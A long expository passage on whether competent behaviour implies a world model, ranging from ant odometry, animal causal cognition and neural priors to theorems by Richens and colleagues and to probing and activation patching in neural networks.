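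Vision might contribute to the extra errors, but probably not much. *Two distance memories in desert ants* reports that ants also measure distance by the flow of the ground past their eyes. An ant on stumps has its eyes closer to the ground, so the ground seems to pass faster and the ant might stop too soon. An ant on stilts might walk too far for the opposite reason. But if ants measured distance by vision alone, misleading patterns under their feet in an earlier experiment should have stretched a 10-metre return to 26 metres. The ants walked only 11.24 metres, which makes vision's contribution about 8%. The channels in the stilts experiment also had floors of sand too fine for the ants to see the grains. The stride explanation accounts for the direction of every error, but by the follow-up's figures it accounts for only about half to two-thirds of the size, and the rest remains unexplained.

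The ant's running estimate of distance fits the conditions for a representation well. It varies with how far the ant has gone, the ant uses it to decide when to start searching, it guides the ant when the nest is out of sight, and it can be wrong, as it was for the ants on stilts. The ant does not seem to have a comparable representation of its leg length. If it tracked its leg length and used that to estimate distance, the change in leg length at the feeder should have altered the estimate and reduced the error.

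It is easy to get wrong exactly what the ant assumes. It need not assume that a stride is 13 millimetres long. Let D be the distance to the feeder. An ant whose strides have length s₁ takes D/s₁ strides to get there. If it takes the same number home, with strides of length s₂, it will walk

D × s₂/s₁.

The length that the ant's nervous system assigns to a stride cancels out, so the mechanism succeeds if homeward strides are as long as outward ones. The experimenters broke this condition by operating on the ants at the feeder, halfway through the trip. But the ant does allow for some changes in stride length. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* points out that the stride integrator accounts for the length of strides as well as their number, since length varies with speed and load. So the ant seems to assume something like a fixed relation between how its legs move and how far they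 carry it, rather than strides of equal length.

The researchers put the operated ants back in the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. This time the ants had walked out on their altered legs, and they searched in nearly the right place, at 10.55 metres on stilts and 10.25 metres on stumps. Carey said they had adjusted their pedometer after getting used to their new legs. But the formula predicts the same result without any adjustment, because s₁ and s₂ are equal again. The ants also had no reason to adjust, since round trips on the same legs brought them home correctly and gave them no sign that anything had changed.

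Researchers could look for real adjustment by testing an ant on a distance it remembers from before the operation. They could take an ant that had learned the distance to a feeder 10 metres away and keep it from that feeder while it made other trips on stilts. If it then overshot the feeder, it would still be relying on the relation between steps and distance that held for its old legs.

*Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* describes how ants' path integration stays accurate when part of the journey leads over a series of hills. Hills disturb an ant's stride count much as stilts do, because the walk over them is longer than the straight line home. It makes sense that selection would produce a correction for hills but not for leg length. Slopes can differ between the way out and the way home, whereas an adult ant's legs do not grow, so an ant would rarely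 gain anything by keeping track of their length.

### Traps and levers

The ant's assumption concerns its own body. Psychologists have often used the trap tube to test whether animals understand how other objects affect one another. The tube is transparent, with food inside and a hole in the floor that leads to a closed trap. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it inserts the stick at the wrong end, it pushes the food into the trap.

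In the early 1990s Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to four capuchin monkeys, and only one learned to solve it reliably. They then turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed up and could not catch anything. The monkey still avoided it. She could have been following a rule such as "insert the stick at the end farther from the food", which works when there is an open trap in the middle of the tube. The rule encodes the belief that food pushed over the middle will be lost, but a monkey could follow it without knowing what a hole does.

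The upside-down tube is a poor test of this, though, because the monkey got her food whichever end she used. Francisco Silva and colleagues gave adults a similar task in 2005, and the adults also tended to avoid the trap when it could not catch anything, though they presumably understood how holes work. An experimenter learns more by changing the tube so that an animal loses food if it keeps to its old habit, for instance by moving the trap away from the middle.

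Some animals pass such tests. Torresan and Baltieri describe chimpanzees that chose the correct end almost at once in differently arranged tubes, which a rule about distance would not explain, though other researchers dispute this reading. In 2009 Alex Taylor and colleagues reported that three of six New Caledonian crows learned to solve a tube with two holes. These three also solved a task where they had to pull food across a table without dragging it into a hole. The table looked very different from the tube, so the crows had probably learned something about holes and objects, but they could still have learned a more general rule, such as never moving food towards a gap.

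Torresan and Baltieri report a demanding standard proposed by Visalberghi and her colleagues, that an animal understands a causal relation only if it can see or suppose something that connects the two events. By this standard, learner B does not understand its levers, however quickly it updates its averages, because it does not represent what happens between the press and the food.

Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats represent one event as the cause of others. They taught rats that a light was followed sometimes by a noise and sometimes by food. Rats that later heard the noise alone searched for food, as though the noise meant that the light had come on. The researchers then gave some rats a lever that produced the noise, and these rats searched less after pressing it. Rats that had only linked the noise with food should have searched just as much, whatever made the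 noise. If the rats represented the light as the cause of both noise and food, however, they could attribute the noise to their own press and not take it as a sign of food.

The rats may have searched less because pressing the lever left them less time to look for food. Blaisdell's experiment counts against this explanation, because the drop in searching depended on which event the rats had learned to treat as the cause. But when Dominic Dwyer and colleagues repeated the test in 2009, searching dropped after a lever press regardless of the causal arrangement. Torresan and Baltieri add that even the original result does not show that a rat could use its knowledge to bring about something it wanted.

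### Better wheels without better theories

People have language and can reason about causes, but they also inherit tools that work for reasons their makers may not know. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether such tools can improve without anyone understanding them better. French students had to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels.

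Two things determine the wheel's speed. It is easier to set spinning when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These conflict because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, and the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The best possible speed was about 154.

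After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first student in each chain got an average of 4.60 right, and the fifth got 4.47. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels got no faster than those from the other chains, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that mentioned both principles. Those who inherited a theory about one principle did better on questions about it but worse on questions about the other. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, which may be why they missed what the theory left out.

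A successful design can therefore encode more about the track than its latest user knows, but the students did have some understanding. The test offered three answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference"), so guessing would give an average score of 3.3, and they scored above that from the start. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the anthropologist Olivier Morin as saying that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. He noted that students avoided adjustments that would have made both factors worse. So selection among wheels explains some of the improvement, but people had already used some understanding in choosing which wheels to try.

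François Osiurak and colleagues thought the test had missed a real improvement in understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of their 2021 reply, they explain that "no difference" was never the right answer. If students expected each answer to be right about equally often, they might have wrongly chosen "no difference" a third of the time. Even someone who understood the wheel well would then have scored only about 6.7, leaving less room to detect an improvement. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, replaced the test with two new ones of 24 questions each, and added a control group that had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding and speed both rose along the chains.

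That undermines the claim that understanding does not improve, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster, because students later in a chain see better wheels and could learn from them why those designs work better. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a further experiment on this question and argues that reasoning plays a stronger role, with people reconstructing a good design instead of copying it blindly. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, accept that people reason about tools but object that learning skills without help from others would take each person too much time and energy.

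Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They dropped the "no difference" answer and asked some participants to explain their reasoning as they went. Speeds followed much the same course as in the two French experiments and were close to the maximum by the fourth person in a chain. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment measures what people produce but does not reveal the thinking behind it.

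A chain of careful copiers and a chain of competent engineers could produce equally good wheels as long as the track stayed the same. Changing the track would help us tell them apart. If it suddenly sloped the other way, a wheel with its weight on what used to be the downhill side would tend to roll uphill. People who had only copied the winning design would have to search again, while those who knew why it worked could swap the weights on the left and right spokes.

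### Priors in neurons

A similar problem arises in vision when an image is ambiguous. A shaded disc could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below, and people usually see the bump because they assume light comes from above. Researchers call this kind of assumption a prior, meaning how probable each possibility is before the evidence comes in. An ideal observer multiplies the prior for each possibility by how well it fits the evidence.

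In work from 2010 and 2014, Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli showed how a brain could use a prior without storing it as a separate quantity. Many sensory neurons respond most strongly to one preferred value, such as a vertical edge, and less strongly to values further away. A graph of these responses is called the neuron's tuning curve. To convey as much information as possible with a limited number of neurons and spikes, a brain should have more neurons, with narrower tuning curves, at the values that occur more often. In the simplest version of their theory, the density of neurons is proportional to the prior.

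Another part of the brain can then get the benefit of the prior by adding up over neurons. Let sₙ be the preferred value of neuron n, and let L(sₙ) measure how well that value fits the present evidence. The estimate is

Σ sₙ L(sₙ) / Σ L(sₙ).

The prior affects the answer only because common values have more neurons and so enter the sum more often. This formula has no separate term for it.

Suppose 80% of the edges in an animal's surroundings are vertical (0°) and the rest are tilted by 45°. Its visual system has eight neurons that prefer 0° and two that prefer 45°, so it has a built-in assumption that most edges are vertical. If a blurred image fits both angles equally well, the system's estimate is (8 × 0 + 2 × 45)/10 = 9°. An ideal observer who stored the probabilities would get the same average, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 45 = 9°. If the animal moves somewhere where 80% of edges are tilted, the best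 estimate becomes 36°, but its visual system will keep producing 9° until its tuning changes.

In 1970 Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens raised in cages lit from below still treated shading as though light came from above. Human adults are more flexible. Wendy Adams and colleagues (2004) let people feel shapes whose bumps and hollows matched a light that had moved to one side, and afterwards those people judged shape from shading as though the light had shifted that way.

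Behaviour does not establish that chickens have this prior in their wiring while people have it in some state that they update. Training could have shifted the judgements of Adams's participants by slightly changing the tuning of their neurons, in which case their prior was still only in the wiring, or by changing a separately stored expectation. Measuring how finely people can tell values apart would help a little to distinguish these possibilities, because crowding more neurons around a value should sharpen discrimination there as well as bias judgements of ambiguous cases. But attention and practice can also sharpen discrimination.

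Brain recordings can help distinguish between some of these possibilities. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, studied 139 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. For 20 to 100 trials at a time, the pattern appeared on one side with probability 0.8, and then the favoured side switched without warning. On some trials the pattern was invisible, so a mouse could do better than chance only by using what it had learned from recent trials.

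On these trials the mice were right 58.7% of the time. An observer who knew how the task worked, and who chose each side as often as the evidence so far suggested, would have been right 61.1% of the time. After a switch, the mice recovered with a time constant of about five trials, compared with about two and a half for that observer. So their expectation was a continually updated state, like B's averages.

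Findling and colleagues then decoded the ideal observer's prior from brain activity in the half-second or so before each pattern appeared. They could do this in 73 of 242 regions, or 58 under a stricter analysis that also used a second recording method. These included areas that handle the earliest stages of vision and areas that control movement. When the signal favoured the right, mice were more likely to choose right on trials with no visible pattern. The animals' visible movements did not account for the signal.

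This prior is therefore much more like a represented belief than the one in Ganguli and Simoncelli's spacing. It varies with the situation, can be wrong just after a switch, and correlates with the mouse's choices. But a region might receive a copy of the expectation without contributing to the decision. Testing whether it contributes would require changing the activity there and seeing whether the mouse chose differently. The study's method would also miss a prior that existed only in the spacing of tuning curves, just as a probe would miss A's weight.

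Expectations were also widespread in a task that relied on hearing. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained mice to judge the pitch of tones while the rewards for the two answers changed from block to block. The mice had to keep their expectations about reward from one trial to the next, and these expectations appeared in every region the researchers recorded. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, carried them together with the animals' choices. Information the mice needed only within a single trial was more localised. The researchers could read the sound from the auditory cortex, whatever rewards the mouse expected, and the choice from the secondary motor cortex.

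## Does competent behaviour prove that a system contains a world model?

Researchers had to record from more than two hundred brain regions to find out whether mice kept track of where a pattern was likely to appear. Several theorems bear on whether good enough behaviour could settle such questions by itself. They concern *world models*, meaning information sufficient to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Many researchers also use the term for a map of the current state, such as where the pieces are on a board, but such a map isn't enough on its own to predict what an action will do.

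### Tables of good answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. The judge would take the machine for an intelligent person. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

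Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose among a thousand remarks at each turn, a table covering thirty turns would need 1,000^30 = 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in a capacity to behave sensibly, and a merely possible machine is enough to refute that. The table's size matters more if we want to know what selection or training is likely to produce.

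Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so it is practical to write a program that looks up a good move for each in a table. The program will never lose, and nothing in it predicts the opponent's replies, although whoever compiled the table had to consider them. A theorem that systems which behave competently contain a world model must therefore either assume more than success at one task or use "contains" in a fairly weak sense.

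### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state, and they called this fixed rule a model of the system.

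Conant and Ashby use "model" in a strange way. Suppose the system is the weather, the regulator controls the shutters of a room, and the outcome is how bright the room is. Closed shutters make the room dark in any weather, so a regulator can do as well as possible by keeping them closed all year. This rule gives the same response to sun and cloud, yet by Conant and Ashby's standard it is a model of the weather. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, remark that it takes some imagination to draw the usual lesson from the actual theorem.

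John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the theorem in a 2021 essay. His regulator gets only partial evidence about the system and must store information from it before receiving one of several possible tasks. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that whenever two bodies of evidence imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one task requires different responses. An optimal regulator must then store something different in each case, so an observer could in principle recover those probabilities from its memory.

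Suppose a learner watches the left lever for a while, writes itself a note, and forgets everything else. If it will only have to choose between that lever and one that pays 0.3, the note can just read "left". Learner A's weight is equivalent to this one-word note. If the learner might instead have to choose between the left lever and another whose payoff it will learn only later, the note must record, in some code, how often it expects the left lever to pay. If it might also have to bet on long runs of food, the note must record how sure it is of that figure.

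### Coping with tampering

Richens and Everitt made the environment unpredictable, rather than the task as Wentworth did. They asked what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment, without practising in the new conditions. They tell the agent what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to discover the change itself would also need whatever this one needs.

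Suppose the lever box has a lamp that is on when the left lever is live and off when it is dead. The lever's circuit might light the lamp, or the lamp's switch might also power the lever. In ordinary use the difference doesn't matter, because pressing the left lever when the lamp is on works either way. But if an experimenter switches the lamp on by hand, the lever becomes live only in the second case.

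Suppose the lamp's switch does power the left lever, which delivers food with probability 0.8 when the lamp is on. The right lever delivers food with probability 0.3 whether the lamp is on or off. The experimenter covers the lamp, switches it on with probability q, and tells the agent what q is. The left lever now delivers food with probability 0.8q, so a good agent will change from right to left as q passes 0.375. An observer who knows the right lever's probability can divide 0.3 by 0.375 and get 0.8. If the lamp were only an indicator, the agent's choice would not depend on q. The observer can therefore learn whether the lamp controls the food, and how strongly, just from which lever the agent presses.

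Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the type they consider, an observer can use the agent's best policies to work out the whole network of causes that affect the reward, including causal links between variables that the agent never sees. The observer needs the best policy for every change that fixes, shifts or flips a single variable, and for every random mixture of such changes. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as those where a variable alters how widely rewards vary but not their average.

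Real agents fall short of the best policy, and their *regret* is the average reward they lose as a result. If the regret is small after every change, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

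The theorem assumes that the agent acts correctly after every possible act of tampering, which is a very demanding premise. Such an agent has in effect answered many causal questions, so it is not so surprising that we can work out the causes from its answers. It is more surprising that a single decision reveals so much about variables further back in the causal chain. Few animals would meet the premise. The ants on stilts went wrong after one change to their legs, so the theorem gives us no reason to credit them with a causal model of walking. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the reward by changing the environment, which includes diagnosing a patient but excludes walking home. Richens and Everitt adopted this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that they could remove it.

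### Choices that reveal probabilities

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because "the world is its own best model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) aims to show that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have a model of the world.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. A world model has to get these *transition probabilities* right. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not directly. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the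 number of steps in its longest sequence.

The agent need not be perfect. It has a *failure rate* d if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − d) times as often as the best possible agent would. For example, if d = 0.5 and the best possible agent would achieve one of these goals 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

Suppose an observer wants to find P, the probability that pressing the left lever brings food, just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

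1. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives. The agent can start by pressing left, and then get food *at most* k times in fifty further presses of the left lever. Or it can start by pressing right, and then get food *more than* k times in fifty presses of the left lever.
2. The agent can't pursue both, so its opening press shows which alternative it has chosen.
3. The observer repeats this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When k is small, the agent is almost sure to get food more than k times, so it should open with the right lever. When k is large, it should open with the left.
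4. The best agent switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which is close to 50P. The observer divides the switching point by fifty.

Each of the fifty trials counts as two steps, one for pressing the lever and one for the result, so with the opening press the goal has a depth of 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

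An agent with failure rate d may choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative's chance of success is at least 1 − d times the other's. At the switching point, the probability of getting that many successes or more and the probability of getting that many or fewer must therefore each be at least (1 − d)/(2 − d). By a standard inequality of Chebyshev's, the switching point then lies within 1/√(1 − d) standard deviations of the average number of successes. For N trials the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the formula for the bound.

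For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is √(0.5/100) ≈ 0.071 if the agent is optimal, and √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if d = 0.5. These are worst cases, and the errors in this example are smaller. An optimal agent switches at exactly k = 25, which gives the correct answer of 0.5. An agent with d = 0.5 might switch anywhere from 23 to 27, so the estimate is off by at most 0.04. That is surprisingly precise for an agent that may succeed only half as often as it could.

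P can be estimated from the choices of even a very poor agent if it can manage deep enough goals. For d = 0.99, a depth of 5,001 again guarantees an error of at most 0.1. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P. Such an agent would start with the left lever even at k = 0, since it will probably get no food in fifty presses. An agent in a box where the left lever never gave food would do the same.

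### Which goals require a model

An optimal agent whose goals all concern the next step, like learner A, doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices don't constrain any individual transition probability. If the agent always presses the left lever when it wants food immediately, the left lever must be at least as likely to deliver food as the right one, but the probability could be 0.8 for both levers or 0.01 for both.

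Success at long goals doesn't prove that an agent has a world model either. If every goal is a list of places to visit in order, with no deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually complete it, however long the list, because it can get from any state to any other. It succeeds as often as the best possible agent without having learned anything. The proof depends on either-or goals, which force the agent to choose between uncertain outcomes before trying either. Richens and colleagues' claim that no agent can generalise to long tasks without learning a world model is true only if the tasks include such choices.

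They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random activity. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Deeper goals hardly helped the least experienced agents, whose error was still 0.155 at depth 600, presumably because what they had learned about the environment was wrong. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

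But the researchers had designed these agents to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover an agent's existing model from its choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### In the policy, but where in the agent?

Richens and colleagues claim only that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

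That result is about encoding a belief, not representing one. An optimal agent that switches at k = 25 makes the best choices only if P is between about 0.49 and 0.51, so it encodes the belief that P lies in that range.

A look-up table can also satisfy the theorem. For the goals about the left lever, the table would need 51 rows to give the opening press, one for each k from 0 to 50. The first 25 rows would read "right" and the other 26 "left". Anyone who counted the rows could work out that the left lever produces a reward about half the time. But the machine uses only one row for each goal, and no row records how often the lever produces a reward. That information is in the pattern of the rows, which nothing in the machine examines. In Kirsh's terms it is far from explicit, because extracting it requires many separate queries and a calculation.

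Richens and colleagues also suggest that a world model must be encoded in the *activations* of any sufficiently capable agent, because its policy depends on them. This is right only if we consider the activations for all goals together. When a network receives the goal with k = 24, its activations need only contain enough information to choose "right". The figure 0.5 need not appear in them for that goal or any other. It could be spread across the weights, which determine how the network responds to each goal. We can find out whether a particular network calculates with P only by looking inside it.

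An older way to infer beliefs from choices comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though maximising some utility under some set of probabilities. But those probabilities may have nothing to do with the world. Richens and colleagues point out that we might be able to fit beliefs and desires even to a policy that acts purely at random. Their own theorem ties the recovered probabilities to the real ones by assuming that the agent succeeds. Because of this assumption, an observer who watches only an agent's choices could underestimate what it knows if it has an excellent world model but plans badly with it.

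### New goals and new environments

An agent can know enough to pursue any goal in its environment without knowing what causes what. Suppose again that the lamp and the left lever go on and off together. To plan for a goal such as getting food and then leaving with the lamp off, the agent needs to know how probable each combination of lamp and lever is after each action. These probabilities can be the same whether the switch powers the lever or the lever's circuit lights the lamp. The agent would not need to know which arrangement is the real one unless somebody interfered with the lamp.

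More generally, if X and Y change in the same step, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

Transition probabilities still contain some causal information, because they describe what the agent's own actions do. If the agent can either press the lever or wait, they include how often food follows each action, which allows the comparison that learner B could not make. So if pressing the lever produces food, a sufficiently general agent must encode the belief that it does, though it need not encode anything about how the lever works. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agents must have.

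### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If an agent may toss a coin to choose between the two alternatives, its failure rate has to be below one half. The alternatives exclude each other and between them cover every result, so a coin toss gives an overall chance of success of exactly one half. That is at least half of the best possible chance, whatever P is, and the agent's behaviour reveals nothing. Below one half, the observer looks for the point where the agent starts to favour the other alternative. With N trials, the error is at most

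√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d) ).

For P = 0.5 and fifty trials, the bound is 0.11 for an optimal agent and 0.14 for one with d = 0.25. It is looser than the bound for agents that don't randomise, but it still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

The same bound holds if the agent sees only part of its surroundings, or even none of them. The goals have no deadline, so a blind agent that moves at random will keep coming back to the lever and pressing it. Its only real decision is the opening move, and it has to know the odds to get that right. The result depends on defining goals by the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Rewarding speed might also make the theorem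 false.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, conclude that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Their result assumes that an observer can restart the agent and reproduce the same history, so that the observer can query it repeatedly from the same position. Approximate restarts add only a small error and greatly reduce the number of samples the observer needs.

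Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The either-or goals in the original proof allow successes and failures in any order, and fifty trials have 2^50, or about 10^15, possible orders. A choice between two unbroken runs is enough. For example, if the right lever gives food with probability 0.3, a good agent would rather aim for three presses without food, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, than for food on a single press. With four presses, the probability of no food drops to 0.240, and the agent should prefer the single success. These two choices alone show that the lever gives food with a probability between about 0.276 and 0.318.

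### How much a single goal requires

Most of the mechanisms, from the tick to learner A, have one goal or very few. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information a policy for a single goal provides about the environment. Their environment has n states (n no longer means depth) and m actions in each, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. An observer initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal.

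With n states and m actions, there are m^n policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues show that exactly one of them is optimal in almost every environment, and that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. The shares are equal because exchanging the effects of some actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, and this pairs the two sets of environments one to one. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/m^n of them, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends on the state, as long as some states are better than others.

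For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the earlier test, that is 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. This is a very small part of a full world model, which would have to specify 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities. But 46 bits is also the most that a list of one action per state can hold about anything, so in that sense every bit of an optimal policy is about the environment.

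But the list is just a look-up table with 20 rows. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form an internal world model must take. Also, only an observer who knows what the reward is and that the policy is optimal could learn anything about the environment from the list.

### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked in a 2019 essay whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Agent-like architecture usually means something like separate parts for a goal, a world model, and a search for actions that would achieve the goal. Garrabrant said the question was vague and doubted that the answer was yes, but he thought it was worth looking for definitions that would make the implication true.

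He did not think that a giant look-up table refuted the conjecture, because something had to fill in the table. His longer version of the conjecture was that there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process drew our attention to it. Block's machine fits this version, since its programmers thought up the replies. The tick is a harder case, because natural selection produced its well-aimed drop, and selection has no model of mammals or of butyric acid. We could call the many generations of trial and error a search, but then the conjecture would be true of ticks only because "agent-like" meant very little.

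Limits on computing power can count against the conjecture, even though they rule out giant tables. An agent with five actions that considers every plan ten steps ahead must compare 5^10 (nearly ten million) sequences, whereas a *heuristic*, a ready-made rule that works in most cases, may take a single step. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argued on these lines that if training favours fast systems, it will tend to produce heuristics instead of internal search. If it favours systems with short descriptions, it will tend to produce search, because one short procedure can replace many heuristics.

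Neither consideration shows whether a system represents its world. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A table of opening moves for all the fifty-trial goals would need 51 rows for each combination, or 102,000 rows. An obvious way to shorten it is to store only the point in each set of rows where the opening move switches, which takes 2,000 numbers and no search. For a lever that gives a reward half the time, the stored number would be 25.

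That 25 could be a rule for choosing an opening move or an estimate of how often the lever delivers food. If the system uses it only to answer fifty-trial goals, it looks like a rule. If the system also uses it to predict about 15 successes in thirty presses, or a one-in-four chance of getting food twice in a row, it is much more plausible that the number represents how often the lever delivers food.

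## How can researchers tell a represented belief from a built-in assumption?

Researchers usually have to look inside a system to find out whether a stored number such as 25 is a rule or an estimate. This is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can precisely alter a language model's activations and weights and restore the model's starting state whenever they like. It is harder to know what a particular reading or alteration shows.

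### Reading a state with a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs a network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and labels each record with the quantity of interest. The probe learns to predict the labels from the activations, and the researcher tests it on new inputs. Because the probe receives only the activations, they must contain any information it uses about a new input.

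But the network may not have worked out the answer that a probe finds. The network that multiplies a current by a resistance to get a voltage might first just copy the two inputs into its activations. A linear probe, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, can read the current or the resistance from these copies, but it can't multiply them together. A more flexible probe could learn to multiply, and would then output the voltage before the network has calculated it.

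In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this problem. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the *control task*, they instead gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

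A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising the random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten reduced its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6%, while its accuracy on parts of speech was still 97.2%.

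Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold the information. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. That would help a probe identify parts of speech even if the layer contained little about grammar, because many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech.

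Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real English, but always has the same label in a control task. The best model for a control task therefore only memorises labels, so the task may reveal little about how a probe handles real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model itself. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't help with random labels. They plausibly can, since anything that makes words easier to identify makes their labels easier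 to memorise.

Control tasks remain a common baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one. Some newer probes take the difference between a network's activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, so they are much less able to memorise labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) checks such probes against random directions as well as random labels.

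A selective probe shows that a layer contains some information in an accessible form. The network may still not use it.

### Changing a state to see what follows

The usual way to test whether a network uses a representation is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. Suppose one copy of learner B has practised in a box where the left lever gives more reward, and another in a box where the right lever does. If the researcher gives the first copy the second one's averages, it should start pressing the right lever. Patching has the advantage of inserting a state that the network itself produced, whereas a number the researcher made up might never normally occur in the network.

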